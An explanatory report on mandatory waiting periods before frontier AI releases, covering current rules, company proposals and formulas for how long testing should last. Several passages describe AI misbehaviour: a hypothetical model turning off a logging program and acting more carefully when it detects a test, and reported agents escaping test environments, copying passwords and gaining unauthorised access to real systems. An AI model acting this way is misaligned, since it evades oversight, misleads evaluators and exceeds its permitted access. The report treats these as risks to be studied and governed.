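# Mandatory waiting periods before frontier AI releases and what they reveal about safety

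## What a waiting period is and how it could produce safety information

In AI governance, a waiting period is a required minimum time before a developer may release a frontier model or use it for a stated purpose. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. "General-purpose" is used here roughly as in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), to describe a system that learns patterns from large amounts of data and can then do many different tasks. That breadth causes much of the difficulty of testing such a model. What it can do depends on the prompts, tools and other software that people attach to it, and Ziosi and colleagues consider methods for anticipating misuse still immature. So nobody can write a complete list of tests beforehand, and a developer always releases a model with some questions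 unanswered.

Waiting periods are one proposal for answering a few more of those questions first. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed a legal wait of about 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help to build its successor. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version itself, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Whether a wait improves a decision depends on what people do during it, which depends a good deal on how drafters write the rule.

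### From training to release

A developer begins with pre-training, which adjusts the model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its behavior) until the model predicts a huge body of text and other data well. More training follows, much of it reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards successful attempts at tasks. Testing overlaps with both stages. Evaluators check whether the model could help someone attack computer systems or make a biological weapon, whether it stays within its instructions, and whether people can get around its safeguards. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (a 2025 proposal for four governing institutions) recommends running these evaluations during training as well as after it, to catch threats earlier.

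The next stage is internal deployment, when the developer's own staff and systems use the model, often well before anyone outside can. Outside access usually widens gradually. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises a gradient described by the policy researcher Irene Solaiman, which runs from a fully closed model through staged release, hosted access and access for other companies' software to downloadable weights and full openness. In a staged release, the developer gives access to a few users first and then to more in steps. The developer can monitor use and cut people off as long as the model runs on its own machines, but not once outsiders have copied the weights.

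A wait could come at almost any point in this sequence. It could come before training starts, as when Anthropic moved the pre-training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argues that the industry's older safety frameworks dealt mainly with finished models. OpenAI now writes safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a step is safe enough) before large reinforcement learning runs, as Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reported. A wait could also come between the end of training and internal use, or between ordinary internal use and use in building the next model. Later, it could come before the first outside customers get access, between the steps of a staged release, before public release, or before the weights are published. Publishing the weights deserves special care because it is the only step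 that nobody can undo.

A rule that delays only the public release still lets the company use the model internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists AI research, generating training data, evaluating models and maintaining core infrastructure among the most important internal tasks. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) places internal use upstream of public release, because what a company's strongest model does in-house shapes every later product. A model could therefore do its most consequential work during a long wait before public release.

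### Five choices that define a waiting period

The drafters of a rule have to decide what the waiting period blocks. Anthropic's 14-day trial blocks only the use of a new model in research meant to make the next generation more capable. If the model passes the company's checks for internal use, staff may still use it for safety and security research. A total block would be safer in one respect, but staff would learn less about the model. Companies' promises are often vague about what they block. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) could not establish whether Amazon's commitment to withhold deployment covers use inside Amazon, since some passages mention only public deployment.

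A waiting period also needs a clock trigger, the event that starts the count. If the trigger is the end of training, developers can partly choose the date, because they often go on adjusting a model right up to its release. A firmer trigger is filing a fingerprint, a short code computed from the weights that changes if anyone alters even one of them. This ties the wait to a particular version, so testers and the public get the same model. But if every change restarts the clock, a developer who finds a small flaw on day 25 has a reason to leave it in. A sensible rule would need some exception for repairs, and someone would have to judge what counts as a repair.

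A wait can run for a fixed time or until the developer meets a condition. OpenAI leans toward conditions. Its *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that progress past successive capability thresholds should require a demonstration of sufficient safeguards, and gives no number of days. Conditions tie progress directly to safety, but someone must judge whether the developer has met them, and a company that judges itself may be too quick to decide that it has. A fixed time is harder to dispute, but it ends regardless of what anyone has learned. Anthropic combines the two approaches. It set its training delay at a minimum of six weeks and, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported, will extend it if safety and security work falls short by January.

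Someone also needs the power to extend the wait or end it early. Amodei's legislative proposal would let the responsible agency extend it. If the developer alone can shorten the wait, it is closer to a voluntary commitment than a requirement.

The default at expiry, meaning what happens if time runs out before the reviewer has finished, probably matters more than the number of days. If the release goes ahead, an understaffed reviewer is at a disadvantage because it is slow, and a developer gains by handing over important files late. If the release stays blocked, the developer has a strong incentive to cooperate, but the reviewer has no deadline. Officials who expect blame for a disaster, but not for delaying a useful product by six months, may take their time.

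### How it differs from a review window, a staged release and a pause

A waiting period sets the minimum time a developer must wait before releasing a model, even if outside testers finish early or never start. A review window instead limits how long an outside body has to test the model, and the developer doesn't have to wait for it to end unless a rule requires that. News reports often confuse the two, partly because a single rule can contain both.

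Staged release, like a waiting period, delays access for most people, but it produces information from the outsiders who are already using the model. A waiting period that blocks all outside access produces no information from customer use. The two are easy to combine by setting a minimum time at each stage before the next group gets access.

A general pause would stop the development of stronger models across a company, a country or the world, whereas a waiting period applies to one model for a limited time and lets work on others continue. Amodei has publicly distinguished the two. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up, and two months later *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable". Critics who want stricter limits consider waiting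 periods irrelevant. Representative Greg Casar responded to the second essay by promoting a bill, written with Senator Bernie Sanders, to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A sixty-day wait makes little difference for a model that is too dangerous ever to release, unless people use the time to discover the danger.

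### Whose decision, and what counts as information

Safety information here means evidence about a model's dangers or safeguards that could change the decision to release it. This excludes results that confirm what the decision-maker already assumed and alarming results that reach them after the weights are public. The same finding can be safety information for one decision-maker and not for another, because they would act on different evidence.

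Today the company that develops a model usually decides whether to release it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the process. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can approve a deployment or ask for further evaluation or stronger protections, so a bad test result can lead to action. But the people who make the final decision work for a company that earns money from the release.

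A regulator could instead hold the power to stop a release. The 2025 proposal for four institutions would eventually let regulators authorise the deployment of high-risk models or demand more tests and safeguards first. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing and government power to block dangerous models. A third option is a board with several parties, for instance the developer, a government agency and independent evaluators. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) proposes something close to this, arguing that government, academia and civil society should determine and oversee the thresholds for unacceptable risk. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), outsiders at most laboratories can currently ask, warn or publish but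 cannot stop anything. A waiting period at these laboratories can therefore give outsiders information without letting them block a release because of it.

### Three routes, and thirty days in which none of them opens

Suppose a company called Larkspur finishes a model, Heron, and files Heron's fingerprint on 1 March. A rule blocks public release for 30 days, during which Larkspur may use Heron internally. A regulator may extend the wait once, but if it does nothing, the release goes ahead.

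A waiting period gives evaluators time to run longer tests. Larkspur's evaluators put Heron in charge of a simulated company network for twelve days, because an afternoon's test would miss a habit that appears only after a week of unattended work. On day 11, Heron switches off a logging program that was slowing it down. Without the rule, customers would have had the model by then. People also need time to interpret the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological dangers, asks developers to state how long their safety teams had to consider the findings before deployment, and treats a few hours or days as a sign of haste. Even a month may be too little. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.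 A 30-day wait that began when they first noticed the traffic would have ended before the audit.

Delay can also make people more willing to disclose evidence. An engineer at Larkspur noticed in February that Heron behaves more carefully when a task looks like a test. Raising this the day before a launch would mean asking the whole company to postpone on a hunch. If a mandatory wait still has 30 days to run, the engineer can raise it more easily, and staying silent won't bring the release forward. A fixed wait doesn't reward disclosure, though. If good evidence can shorten the wait, Larkspur has a reason to show the regulator its reassuring results, and obvious gaps in its file start to look bad. Something similar may happen on a board whose members all lose by waiting while they disagree, under conditions that committee theorists have worked out. But if worrying evidence can extend the wait,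 whoever most wants the launch has a new reason to hide it.

The remaining route is evidence from outside Larkspur. Suppose that on day 20 a competitor reports that its agents copied passwords off a test machine, and Larkspur's staff search their own records for the same behavior and find it twice. Something similar has happened in practice. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of their test environments, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three cases, later four, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. No waiting period prompted that search, so the episode shows only that one laboratory's disclosure can expose another's problem. The only thing a wait would add is that the release decision would still be open when the news came. And if every developer waited at once, fewer people would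 be using new models, so there might be less news to wait for.

The same 30 days could also go differently. Larkspur did all its testing before it filed the fingerprint, so on 2 March its evaluators move on to the next model. Outside testers receive their logins on day 26 and can see only the chat window. The blogger thezvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that laboratories which promised evaluators the access of an employee have delivered less, and doubts that required tests will have any force. The engineer says nothing, because nobody asks and the launch date is already in the advertisements. No competitor reports anything. On day 29 an official opens the file and finds a long, fluent safety case drafted by an AI system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that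 such a document can look coherent although no human involved understands the argument well enough to defend it. The official reads the summary, the waiting period ends, and Heron goes on sale.

Larkspur can now report a clean wait, meaning one that ended with no serious defect found. A company whose evaluators searched hard for all 30 days and found none could report the same thing, and a regulator could not tell the two companies apart from the dates alone.

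## Waiting times in current rules and proposals

The thirty-day rule in Heron's story is invented, and real rules seldom include a similar wait. California, New York and the European Union require documents from frontier developers but let them choose when to release. The only US federal measure that mentions a number of days is voluntary. The longer periods come from proposals, some of them written by companies that would have to wait.

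### Thirty voluntary days in the United States

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", on 2 June 2026. According to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, federal agencies must build a classified set of tests for advanced hacking ability and decide how strong a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". They must also design a voluntary framework through which a developer can find out whether its model qualifies. The developer would then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, and would work with officials to choose those partners.

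This is a review window, since the 30 days are a maximum and the developer can avoid them by not taking part. The order also rules out any reading that would create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement, so officials who dislike what they find during the review can't use the framework to stop the release. The government does have other tools. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* recounts how it used export controls to delay one of Anthropic's models.

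Taft places the 30-day window before trusted partners get access, so officials see the model before any outside user. Some news reports omitted this detail. Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) described access up to 30 days before a broader release, which could mean that trusted partners were already using the model while the government tested it. Officials see only some models, because the threshold depends on hacking ability. A model that was mediocre at hacking but unusually helpful to someone building a biological weapon could therefore not be covered.

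The 30-day window is shorter than the 90 days in an earlier draft. Trump pulled an earlier version over worries that it would hurt American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). Those worries explain why officials might want a shorter window, but not how long they need to test a model. The order gave agencies including the National Security Agency and the Treasury a 60-day deadline, which passed at the start of August. The framework has been secret since then, so outsiders can't check whether 30 days is enough.

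A voluntary period can still affect release dates. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), another law firm's briefing, advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access. It adds that the framework could become a foundation for firmer federal oversight. Companies that follow this advice will set aside time that may not be used well.

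### Laws that require a report and set no delay

California's SB 53, which is already in force, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and to models trained with more than 10²⁶ elementary calculations. Before such a developer releases a new frontier model to the public, it must publish a transparency report covering its assessments of catastrophic risk, its evaluations and the involvement of outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act contains the same requirements and takes effect at the start of 2027. AI Futures Notes counts both among the laws that could delay public release, and writing a report does take time, but neither law sets a minimum number of days. A company that drafts the report while the model is still in training can publish the two together, so only a developer whose report isn't ready has to wait.

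The reports may also be less informative than they seem. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own safety policy, and takes this as a sign that companies will submit one document for the law and use another for real decisions. That reading is rather harsh, since a company might hold itself to more than the law requires. But thezvi's wider worry, that a less careful company could technically comply with such a law by filing a report that reveals very little, applies to any rule that requires only a document before release.

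The EU AI Act has a lower threshold. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, and protect it against theft. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, explains how to do the assessments. Signatories that have finished them don't have to wait a further period before release.

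China comes closest to a real block on releases. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Officials have 30 working days to process a complete file, but companies have often waited months, partly because the security assessment comes on top of the filing and partly because officials decide when a file is complete. The process is a poor model for the waits in Western proposals, though, because much of the assessment concerns the content the service might produce, and the measures don't apply to systems that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public.

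### OpenAI's evaluator with a deadline

On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for a federal law. Unlike the order, it would require an evaluation before release, carried out by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests frontier models. CAISI could not block a release, and if it failed to finish by a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

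Khan (2026) reviews the blueprint clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology, in a commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Khan's main criticism of the evaluation is that it restrains developers only as far as CAISI can keep up with them.

More staff would not entirely solve the problem. Khan notes that evaluators have no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. The blueprint leaves CAISI to develop the methods later, together with the companies it will be testing. It also ties several duties to "severe risk" without defining the term. If a waiting period starts before the methods exist, it could easily end without the testers learning anything.

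The deadline does stop an overworked office from holding up a harmless model indefinitely. The blueprint would also keep developers liable for severe harms, with no blanket protection for having followed the rules. Khan thinks this liability is what would give the other duties consequences, but finds it stated only as a principle. If courts eventually enforced it, a developer that released an unexamined model would at least be taking a legal risk, but a lawsuit after a disaster is a poor substitute for finding the problem beforehand.

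The blueprint assumes that a new industry of private assessors will grow up alongside CAISI. Khan thinks a government-run assessment could be quicker and more independent, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to cover. The choice of assessor affects the length of any wait, because a new industry may need years before it can complete a competent assessment in 30 or 90 days.

Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, under which developers would test their models for a set of catastrophic risks and answer to an agency with authority to act on the results. Khan compares it to aviation regulation because the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed. A draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, which leaked in October 2026, was much narrower. According to Tech Trenches, a technology blog, only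 the Commerce Department could have asked a federal judge in Washington for a halt, and it would have had to show an imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Officials would need evidence of such a risk before they could stop anything, whereas a waiting period is usually meant to give them time to look for it.

### The objection to delaying only the public release

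The rules and proposals so far apply when outsiders get access to a model. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from the AI Futures Project, a group known for its detailed scenarios of how advanced AI might develop, argues that this is often the wrong moment. In the post's scenario, a company uses a model internally for AI research, and the model helps to build a stronger successor. If the first model has goals that nobody intended, it is in a strong position to pass them on. A test before the successor's public release would then come too late, because the goals would already have been passed on inside the company.

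On this view, a delay also widens the gap between what the company has and what everyone else can see, so politicians and outside researchers have less chance to understand the technology while they can still respond. The post therefore advises against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use. For models close to automating AI research, it suggests reversing the usual order and releasing the model publicly before the company uses it in its own research.

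The case is weaker for other dangers. If the main fear is that a stranger will use the model to make a pathogen, keeping it from strangers is an obvious precaution, and the author accepts that delay probably reduces such misuse in the short term. The author also concedes that public release speeds everyone up, because competitors can copy a model's abilities or use it in their own research, and admits being unsure about the overall balance. The conclusion depends on how much of the danger comes from a model's own aims or from a small group that controls it, and how much from its customers.

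### Sixty to ninety days before a model helps to build its successor

The legal wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed on 30 November 2026 is aimed at the internal stage. In the passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the wait applies to a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" and restricts only its use to improve future frontier models. During the wait, a developer could sell the model or use it for other internal work, unless one of Amodei's other rules prevented that.

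Recursive self-improvement comes in degrees. Companies have used AI for years to write code that filters data or to make their chips run more efficiently. At the far end, a model would build its successor without any human involvement or understanding, and the successor would do the same. Amodei thinks this extreme would be dangerous and that AI may soon be capable of it. A legislator trying to ban it would have to specify, task by task, how much automation is too much. A waiting period avoids that by restricting when a company may use its newest model to develop AI.

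In the passage, Amodei doesn't explain why the range starts at 60 days, or what a company or an agency should have learned by day 90 that it didn't know on day 30.

The proposal also needs a definition of "significantly greater". A developer could release a series of models, each only a little better than the last, and argue that none of them triggers the waiting period. An agency would need a reliable measure of capability to answer that argument, and Khan finds no such measure for self-improvement. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Amodei also wants companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally. Those assessments might supply some of the evidence, though the company being restricted would write them.

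Some evidence suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research. METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to the blog Tech Trenches, METR estimated that the company's models were gaining ability on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times), and that Anthropic's own use of AI probably accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. The blog's author doubts how much this tells us about real work, having found several of the company's new models worse than their predecessors in daily use. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even if METR is right, the wait would remove only part of the speed-up, because researchers would still have the previous model and would lose only the extra help the new one could give.

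Some critics think the proposed waits are much too short. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he expects a slowdown would need an international agreement, and he would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate one. Lifland and Amodei disagree more about how hard it is to make a superintelligent system safe than about waiting periods. A few months per model is a meaningful contribution if a year or two of careful work is enough, but the difference between 60 and 90 days hardly matters if the problem needs decades.

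The proposal is also far from becoming law. Tech Trenches notes that the essay names no bill, sponsor or committee for the speed limit. The blog also suggests there may be a commercial motive, since a large company that has just sold shares to the public can afford these obligations more easily than a small laboratory trying to catch up.

### Fourteen days at Anthropic, and who checks them

Anthropic's 14-day trial is a shorter version of the same wait. Alignment, security and other safety work is exempt. Amodei calls the trial a small first step and an experiment, and says the period may get longer. He gives no reason for choosing 14 days.

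Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, argues that 14-day waits would achieve little. For the sake of argument, he assumes that it takes six more generations of Claude before Anthropic can no longer stop its own AI from seizing control, and that no research happens during each wait. Six waits would then postpone the disaster by 84 days. Both assumptions favour Anthropic, because he thinks six generations may be too many and because research would in fact continue. The same calculation for Amodei's legal proposal gives 360 to 540 days. Häggström welcomes the longer delay but objects that Amodei won't adopt it without a guarantee that competitors will do the same. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any available delay, whatever its rivals do.

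Häggström's arithmetic counts only the time gained, not what anyone might discover in that time. A serious defect found during the third wait could change everything after it. His figures show how little the trial achieves if nobody finds anything, but not whether two weeks is long enough to find such a defect.

Amodei justifies going ahead alone by describing a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a cautious practice is workable and others copy it, partly to compete for staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. Competition also helps to explain why he would go no further alone. He wrote that even postponing Anthropic's next training run by six weeks was "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A single 90-day wait could therefore use up most of a lead,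 if each day without the newest model for research set a company back by close to a full day's progress.

Nobody outside Anthropic appears to be responsible for checking that the company observes the 14-day period. Tech Trenches criticizes the essay for mentioning no log of which computing jobs used the new model, no plan to publish one, and nobody assigned to check. Anthropic also decides which work counts as safety research. Research on making a model follow instructions more reliably reduces some risks but also improves the product, so two honest managers could classify the same job differently.

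Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who are supposed to have roughly the same access as employees, and they might be able to check the waiting period. The essay raises the possibility that an evaluator could judge where safety research ends. If evaluators could see the records of every job run on a new model, they could verify the 14 days fairly easily. But the limited access that thezvi complains about is partly due to companies' wish to protect trade secrets, and a company would want to keep a complete list of its research jobs private. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's warning against treating self-regulation by big technology companies as "a complete solution". He was arguing for legislation, but the warning also applies to the trial.

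The six-week training delay is only a little easier to verify. Anthropic had mentioned a postponement of "more than a month" on 26 October, in the document it filed before selling shares. Tech Trenches is inclined to believe that the company delayed something, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. No similar evidence yet supports the 14-day rule.

### Fingerprints, thresholds and slower development

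A proposal by Anna Wang would set a minimum wait of 10 days, rising to 90, starting when the developer files a fingerprint of the model's weights with an auditor. Its advantage over Anthropic's trial, which starts when training ends, is that someone outside the company has a record of the date and exact version. But the auditor can't tell from the filing alone how the developer used the model in the meantime, so the proposal would suit a wait before public release better than a limit on internal research.

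Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, would replace fixed waiting periods with capability thresholds, and a developer could continue past each one only after meeting a condition. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, takes a similar approach. Thresholds avoid the need to guess in advance how long the safety work will take. But a threshold is useful only if someone specifies it, and Tech Trenches notes that OpenAI's post contains no numeric threshold, timetable or enforcement body. A rule that leaves these open could delay a model for hours or for years.

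*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026, defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI systems above a specified level of capability. It responds to an open letter from more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies, who asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. Under such a scheme, the regulator decides when a class of systems may exist, regardless of when any one company finishes its model. Lifland and colleagues think domestic limits would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less worth stealing. They present the proposals as tentative, the product of less than a week's work.

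### The rules side by side

The table compares the measures by the five choices that define a waiting period. It leaves out Wang's proposal because the length of the wait and the event that starts it are not enough for the comparison.

| Rule or proposal | What it blocks | Clock trigger | Length or condition | Who can change it | Default at expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Nothing by law; government tests before trusted partners get access | Developer gives access | Up to 30 days | Developer, by declining to take part | Release goes ahead |
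| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Public release without a published report | None | Report published; no minimum time | Nobody needs to | No expiry; release may follow the report at once |
| EU AI Act | Sale in the EU without the required safety work | None for release | Assessments and safeguards in place; no minimum time | Nobody needs to | No expiry; release may follow the safety work at once |
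| China's filing rules | Launch of covered public services | Officials accept the file as complete | 30 working days for the filing; security assessment extra | Officials, in effect | Launch stays blocked without approval |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Public release during CAISI's evaluation | Evaluation before release | Until CAISI finishes or its deadline passes | CAISI cannot block release | Release goes ahead |
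| Amodei's legal proposal | Use of a much stronger model to improve future ones | A model with "significantly greater capabilities"; exact event unclear | 60 to 90 days at first | A qualified agency may lengthen it | Research use begins unless extended |
| Anthropic's own trial | The same use, with safety work exempt | End of training | 14 days | Anthropic | Research use begins |
| OpenAI's capability thresholds | Progress past each threshold | Model reaches the threshold | Developer shows sufficient safeguards | No enforcement body named | No expiry; progress stays blocked |

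Under the American measures and proposals with a fixed waiting period, the model becomes available when the period ends, regardless of any findings, unless someone intervenes. Only Amodei's legal proposal gives an outside body the power to intervene. Under the thresholds and the Chinese filing rules, a model is held back until someone is satisfied that it meets the conditions. Neither approach solves the problem of the fluent, unread safety case in Heron's file, because the official can ignore it during a fixed period or approve it unread when release depends on a condition.

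The lengths of these waiting periods have little justification. The order's 30 days followed a dispute about competitiveness, and Amodei offers no calculation for either his 60 to 90 days or Anthropic's 14. A drafter defending 60 days over 14 would have to estimate how many serious defects testers are likely to find between day 15 and day 60.

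## How much a longer test period can find

Whether 60 days of testing is better than 14 depends on how likely the model is to have a serious defect, how quickly testers would find it, how much harm it would do after release, and how much is lost with each day of delay. Nobody has good figures on any of these for frontier models. Still, a short formula shows how they trade off, and software engineers have had nearly the same one since around 1980 to help them decide when to stop looking for bugs.

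### The best fixed wait

Suppose a model has a serious defect with probability p. If the defect is there, testers find it at a rate of r per day, so the chance that they have still missed it after t days is exp(−rt), which falls by the same proportion every day. A defect that nobody finds before release costs L, and each day of delay costs c. Assume for now that the developer fixes whatever the testers find, at no further cost. The expected cost of a fixed wait of t days is then

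ct + pL × exp(−rt)

Delay adds c to this total every day. Testing takes off pLr × exp(−rt) a day, a saving that shrinks because a defect, if there was one, is more and more likely to have turned up already. The time to stop is when a day's saving has fallen to a day's cost, which gives

best wait = (1/r) × ln(pLr/c)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If pLr is no larger than c, even the first day costs more than it saves, and the best wait is zero.

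If p = 0.1, L = 1,000 and c = 1, a missed defect does as much harm as 1,000 days of delay. Releasing the model at once would then do as much harm, on average, as 100 days of delay.

| Detection rate per day | Best wait | Chance of missing a defect that is present | Chance of a defect after a clean wait | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15 days | 5% | 0.6% | 20 |
| 0.05 | 32 days | 20% | 2% | 52 |
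| 0.02 | 35 days | 50% | 5% | 85 |
| 0.01 | None | 100% | 10% | 100 |

Ten out of every hundred such models have a defect, and at a detection rate of 0.05 per day, testers catch eight of those ten in 32 days. The other 92 models finish the waiting period with no defect found, although two of them are defective.

Fast tests need only a short wait, because they find nearly everything in that time. Very slow tests justify no wait, because a day of testing prevents less harm than a day of delay causes. The best wait is longest for tests of intermediate speed. Whatever the detection rate, it is never longer than pL/c days divided by 2.72, which is 37 days here. For 90 days to be the best wait, releasing the model untested would have to do as much expected harm as about 245 days of delay.

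A drafter choosing between 14 and 60 days can also use the formula to get a rough answer. With a detection rate of 0.05, the expected loss is 64 for a 14-day wait and 65 for a 60-day wait, so the choice hardly matters, and both are worse than a month.

The best wait is sensitive to L, the harm from a missed defect. If that harm is ten times as large, the best wait rises from 32 days to 78 at a rate of 0.05, and from zero to 230 days at a rate of 0.01. Two people can therefore accept the same formula and disagree by months if one fears a catastrophe and the other fears an embarrassing bug. The conclusion that slow tests justify no wait holds only for harms of moderate size.

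Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009), in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*, describe the engineers' version, which Amrit Goel and Kazuhira Okumoto devised. It replaces p with the expected number of bugs, and L with the extra cost of fixing a bug after release instead of before. Under their rule, if repairs after release are very expensive relative to the software's usefulness, the best decision is never to use it. The simple formula above always ends in a release, so it is unsuitable for a model that may be too dangerous to release at all.

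### Easy defects turn up first

A single detection rate is unrealistic because some defects are harder to find than others. Suppose a defect is equally likely to be easy to find (a detection rate of 0.2 per day) or hard (0.01 per day). The best wait is then about 14 days. By then, testers will have caught 94% of easy defects but only 13% of hard ones. If they have found nothing, the probability of a defect is still nearly 5%. Testers who assumed the average rate for every defect would estimate 2.4%.

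From day 15 on, the testers are looking almost entirely for hard defects, and they find them too slowly to have justified a wait in the first place. An official who sees few new discoveries in the third week could easily take that as evidence of safety, when the testers have only run out of easy defects.

Awasthi and Chaudhary include two other curves for how discoveries accumulate. In the one by John Musa and Okumoto, the total grows with the logarithm of testing time, so once testing is well under way, going from 10 days to 100 finds roughly as many faults as going from 100 to 1,000. Mitsuru Ohba's curve is S-shaped because some faults depend on others, so testers find few at first and then many. Outside evaluators may face something similar if they spend their first week learning to operate the model. Under his curve, very short waits are even less useful than the simple model implies.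 If a defect takes 20 days to find on average, the chance that testers miss it in the first 14 days is about 59%, compared with 50% under the simple model.

More days also help only if evaluators have something new to run. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model this problem by ranking dangers on a single scale from 0 to 10 and assigning a test sensitivity to each part of the scale. In their model, evaluators report the highest level of danger that any test has demonstrated, which may be below the true level. The chance that they report less than a given level is exp(−S), where S is the total sensitivity between that level and the AI model's true level. This is the same curve as before, with capability in place of days.

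Their simulations set the danger threshold at 5 and compare two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. When sensitivity is constant across the scale, even the weaker set misses a model that has crossed the threshold less than 10% of the time. When sensitivity collapses above level 6, as it would if nobody had built tests for the worst dangers, the weaker set misses the crossing 40% of the time and the stronger one about 10%. When the threshold itself is above the level where sensitivity collapses, both sets miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

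Bova and colleagues measure delays in detection by steps of AI progress, so their results can't be converted into a number of days. Their model assumes that an evaluator learns nothing by repeating an unchanged test on an unchanged AI model. On that assumption, a waiting period without new tests is wasted, and the most valuable testing time comes before the AI model is finished, when evaluators can still build tests for dangers they haven't yet seen. Bova and colleagues also expect competition to shrink investment in those tests, so that they work well for a while and then fail near the threshold. Their numbers are illustrative, because they found it too hard to infer sensitivity from real evaluations.

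### What a clean wait can rule out

The simple model gives the probability that a defect remains only if we already have a figure for p. Medical researchers often don't have one, and they use a shortcut called the rule of three. If a failure happens with probability q in each independent trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. So after n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a version for other confidence levels. At 99%, the 3 becomes about 4.6.

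*Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* applies the rule to a study of the painkiller methoxyflurane. Finding no liver events among 1,250 patients would have put the true rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 such events in that population anyway, so they added a comparison group. AI evaluators also need a comparison, such as the previous model on the same tasks, if the behavior they are counting sometimes happens for innocent reasons.

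For an AI model with many users, the bound is often too weak to be reassuring. If Larkspur runs Heron through 300 independent tasks without an incident, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 10,000 incidents a day if Heron handles a million tasks a day after release. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes three million trials without an incident. Each added day of testing also lowers the bound by less than the day before. At 100 trials a day, the bound is 0.3% after 10 days, 0.1% after 30 and 0.05% after 60.

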